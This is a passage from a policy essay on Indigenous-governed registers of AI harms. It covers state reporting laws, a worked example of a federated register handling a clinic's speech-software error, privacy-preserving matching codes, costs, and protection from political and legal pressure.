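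A nation cannot use public records law to see the reports either, because both states exempt them. California lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the list omits tribal governments. New York allows transfers to "other governmental entities" without defining the term. The Seneca Nation could reasonably argue that it is one, though the state would decide.

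The penalties apply only to large developers, with yearly revenue above $500 million. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), New York's attorney general can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. That Act gives harmed people no right to sue under it. It also makes large developers pay for the new office, which should make the office's funding steadier than a yearly grant. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could try to add a field for Indigenous status without a new law.

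It is too early to judge whether any of these systems reduces harm. There is more evidence that a government can remove a record from public view. A federal commission on missing and murdered Native people heard testimony across the United States for 18 months. A commission member quoted in KTOO's *Report on missing Native people removed from federal websites* says people travelled long distances to testify, "even though it was painful". The government later took the commission's report off its websites. States can also withhold figures. An Oregon official declined to give reporters any numbers on missing Indigenous people because her office was still gathering data, according to OPB's *Secrecy and data issues impede progress on missing and murdered Indigenous people* (2024).

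### One incident in a federated register

A federated register lets each community keep its full records while a small shared office, or hub, receives only agreed fields. The nearest working model is the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada, a non-profit that works under a mandate from First Nations chiefs. Regional First Nations organisations appoint its directors, carry out its health survey and control the data for their own regions, while the centre looks after the national dataset. First Nations have repeated the survey for more than two decades, which is good evidence that separate authorities can produce comparable figures. Although the centre can refuse data to a researcher, it has no power to make a hospital hand over records.

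Suppose the Hill Nation, the River Nation and the city's Indigenous centre each run a register and share a hub. An elder from the Hill Nation calls a regional clinic about chest pain. The clinic's speech software transcribes "chest pain" as "test plan" and books her a routine appointment for nine days later. That night a neighbour drives her to hospital, where doctors treat her for a heart attack.

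1. **Intake.** A health worker at Hill's assembly office writes down the elder's account in her own language and reads it back to her. The full account goes on Hill's server.
2. **Checking.** With the elder's permission, Hill's editor asks the clinic for the call log. It shows the misheard words and the software's version, so the editor records AI involvement as confirmed.
3. **Consent.** The elder agrees to a public warning without her name. The assembly agrees to the word "Indigenous" but does not want Hill identified. The clinic serves 6,000 people from several communities, so naming it will not reveal the nation.
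4. **Translation into shared fields.** Hill's own category for the harm is "an elder left unheard". The editor links it to "physical harm" in the shared list and sends the hub a short record.

| Field | Hill's full record | What the hub receives |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Name, age, contact details | A matching code |
| People | Hill Nation, and her village | Indigenous |
| System | Supplier, version, clinic, call log | Supplier, version, clinic |
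| Harm | An elder left unheard; a heart attack treated late | Physical harm |
| Date | 14 March | January to March |
| AI involvement | Confirmed, with the evidence | Confirmed |
| Permission | The elder's and the assembly's full answers | Public warning allowed; no AI training |

5. **Matching.** River has already sent the hub two cases involving the same software, which seems to make three. But the elder's daughter lives on River land and had reported the same call there. The matching codes reveal the duplicate, so the hub counts two incidents.
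6. **Warning.** The hub asks the clinic and the supplier for a response and publishes an entry saying that the software misheard urgent calls from Indigenous patients. Other clinics can now check which version they use.

Software can create the matching code by turning a name and birth date into a fixed string of characters that nobody can directly reverse. But Hill has only 400 citizens, so anyone with a list of them could convert all 400 and see which string matched. The registers can prevent outsiders from doing this by adding a secret key that the hub does not hold. River's staff would still have the key and could test Hill names, so the two registers need a written rule against it. For very sensitive cases, a telephone call between the two editors, with the elder's permission, is safer than a code.

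Each member keeps control of its own records. If the elder later withdraws, Hill deletes her account and tells the hub to remove the corresponding row. The warning can stay up because River's other case also supports it. Hill can leave the federation with its records, but it cannot delete River's cases. The hub has no access to Hill's files, though it can reject a public accusation that lacks evidence. It can only make requests of the clinic and publish. If the clinic refuses to release its logs, a regulator or a court has to order it to do so.

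### Cost, delay and fragmentation

Running several registers costs more than running one. Suppose each community needs $60,000 a year for a part-time editor and secure storage, and the hub costs $200,000 a year. With ten communities, the total would be $800,000. If sharing a technical host and some staff cut each community's cost to $25,000, the total would fall to $450,000. The communities should hold the encryption keys so that the host can't read the files. A single outside register might cost less than either arrangement, but the elder would be less likely to report to it.

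Decisions about Indigenous data take time. The Sovereign Bodies Institute, for example, holds reviews only twice a year. Editors can divide an entry so that the warning doesn't have to wait for these decisions. The hub could aim to publish a warning about a well-supported software fault within a week, while the assembly takes three months to decide whether Hill wants to be named.

The register could fragment if members record different things, so they need a short list of compulsory shared fields and a common rule for counting a case. Changes to that list should require a vote of the members and enough notice for each to update its forms. If a community declines to share a field, the hub should mark it "withheld", because analysts may take a blank to mean that no harm occurred.

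### Leaders and governments that want control

A community's leaders may use the register to protect themselves. A nation can limit this by giving its register's directors fixed terms and not appointing anyone who runs a service the register may have to examine. In a federation, someone harmed by her own nation's agency should also be able to report directly to the hub or to another member. An outside register needs the same protection, since its directors may have ties to AI companies.

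A government that wants the records may try to compel their release. The Sovereign Bodies Institute could turn down the FBI's request, but a non-profit generally has to obey a valid court order. Tribal governments in the United States have more protection. In *Bonnet v. Harvest* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the Ute Indian Tribe's sovereign immunity protected it from a private company's subpoena for documents. Such immunity does not normally stop the federal government. Keeping sensitive records on a nation's own servers therefore protects them from some demands but not all, and the safest response is to delete names the register no longer needs.

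Governments can also cut a register's funding. In 2012 Canada's federal government stopped funding the National Aboriginal Health Organization, which had helped develop OCAP, and the First Nations Statistical Institute, and both closed. The First Nations Information Governance Centre survived, although it too relies heavily on federal money. A register is safer if no funder provides more than about a third of its budget and it keeps a year's costs in reserve. Few small registers will manage this, so they should at least keep a second copy of the records somewhere that doesn't depend on the same funding.

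### Matching the form to the circumstances

| Circumstances | Suitable form | Essential condition |
|---|---|---|
| An existing public register based on news | Reserved Indigenous votes | Indigenous directors can block decisions on Indigenous data |
| The same register, before it has agreed terms with any nation | Advisers, for a fixed period | It publishes any advice it rejects |
| Testimony about violence, children or a hostile government | Community-held register | A named successor and a plan for closure |
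| Several communities affected by the same systems | Federated register | Common fields and a way to find duplicates |
| A company or agency that refuses to disclose failures | State regulator | Affected people can report, and nations can see reports about their members |

For most Indigenous communities, a federated register is the best long-term choice because it protects testimony and still lets communities warn outsiders. It should work alongside a regulator, since no community register can compel a company to open its files. A nation of 400 people could begin before the whole structure is in place, with one trained worker, a locked file and an agreement with a larger nation to host the data. It could then join a hub once other communities have cases to compare.

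The form of governance matters less where a group has no body entitled to decide for it. An outside register with elected worker directors may serve migrant workers scattered across a city better than a "community-held" one that a single charity controls. If the workers later form an association, it can take over the register under terms the outside body agreed to at the start.
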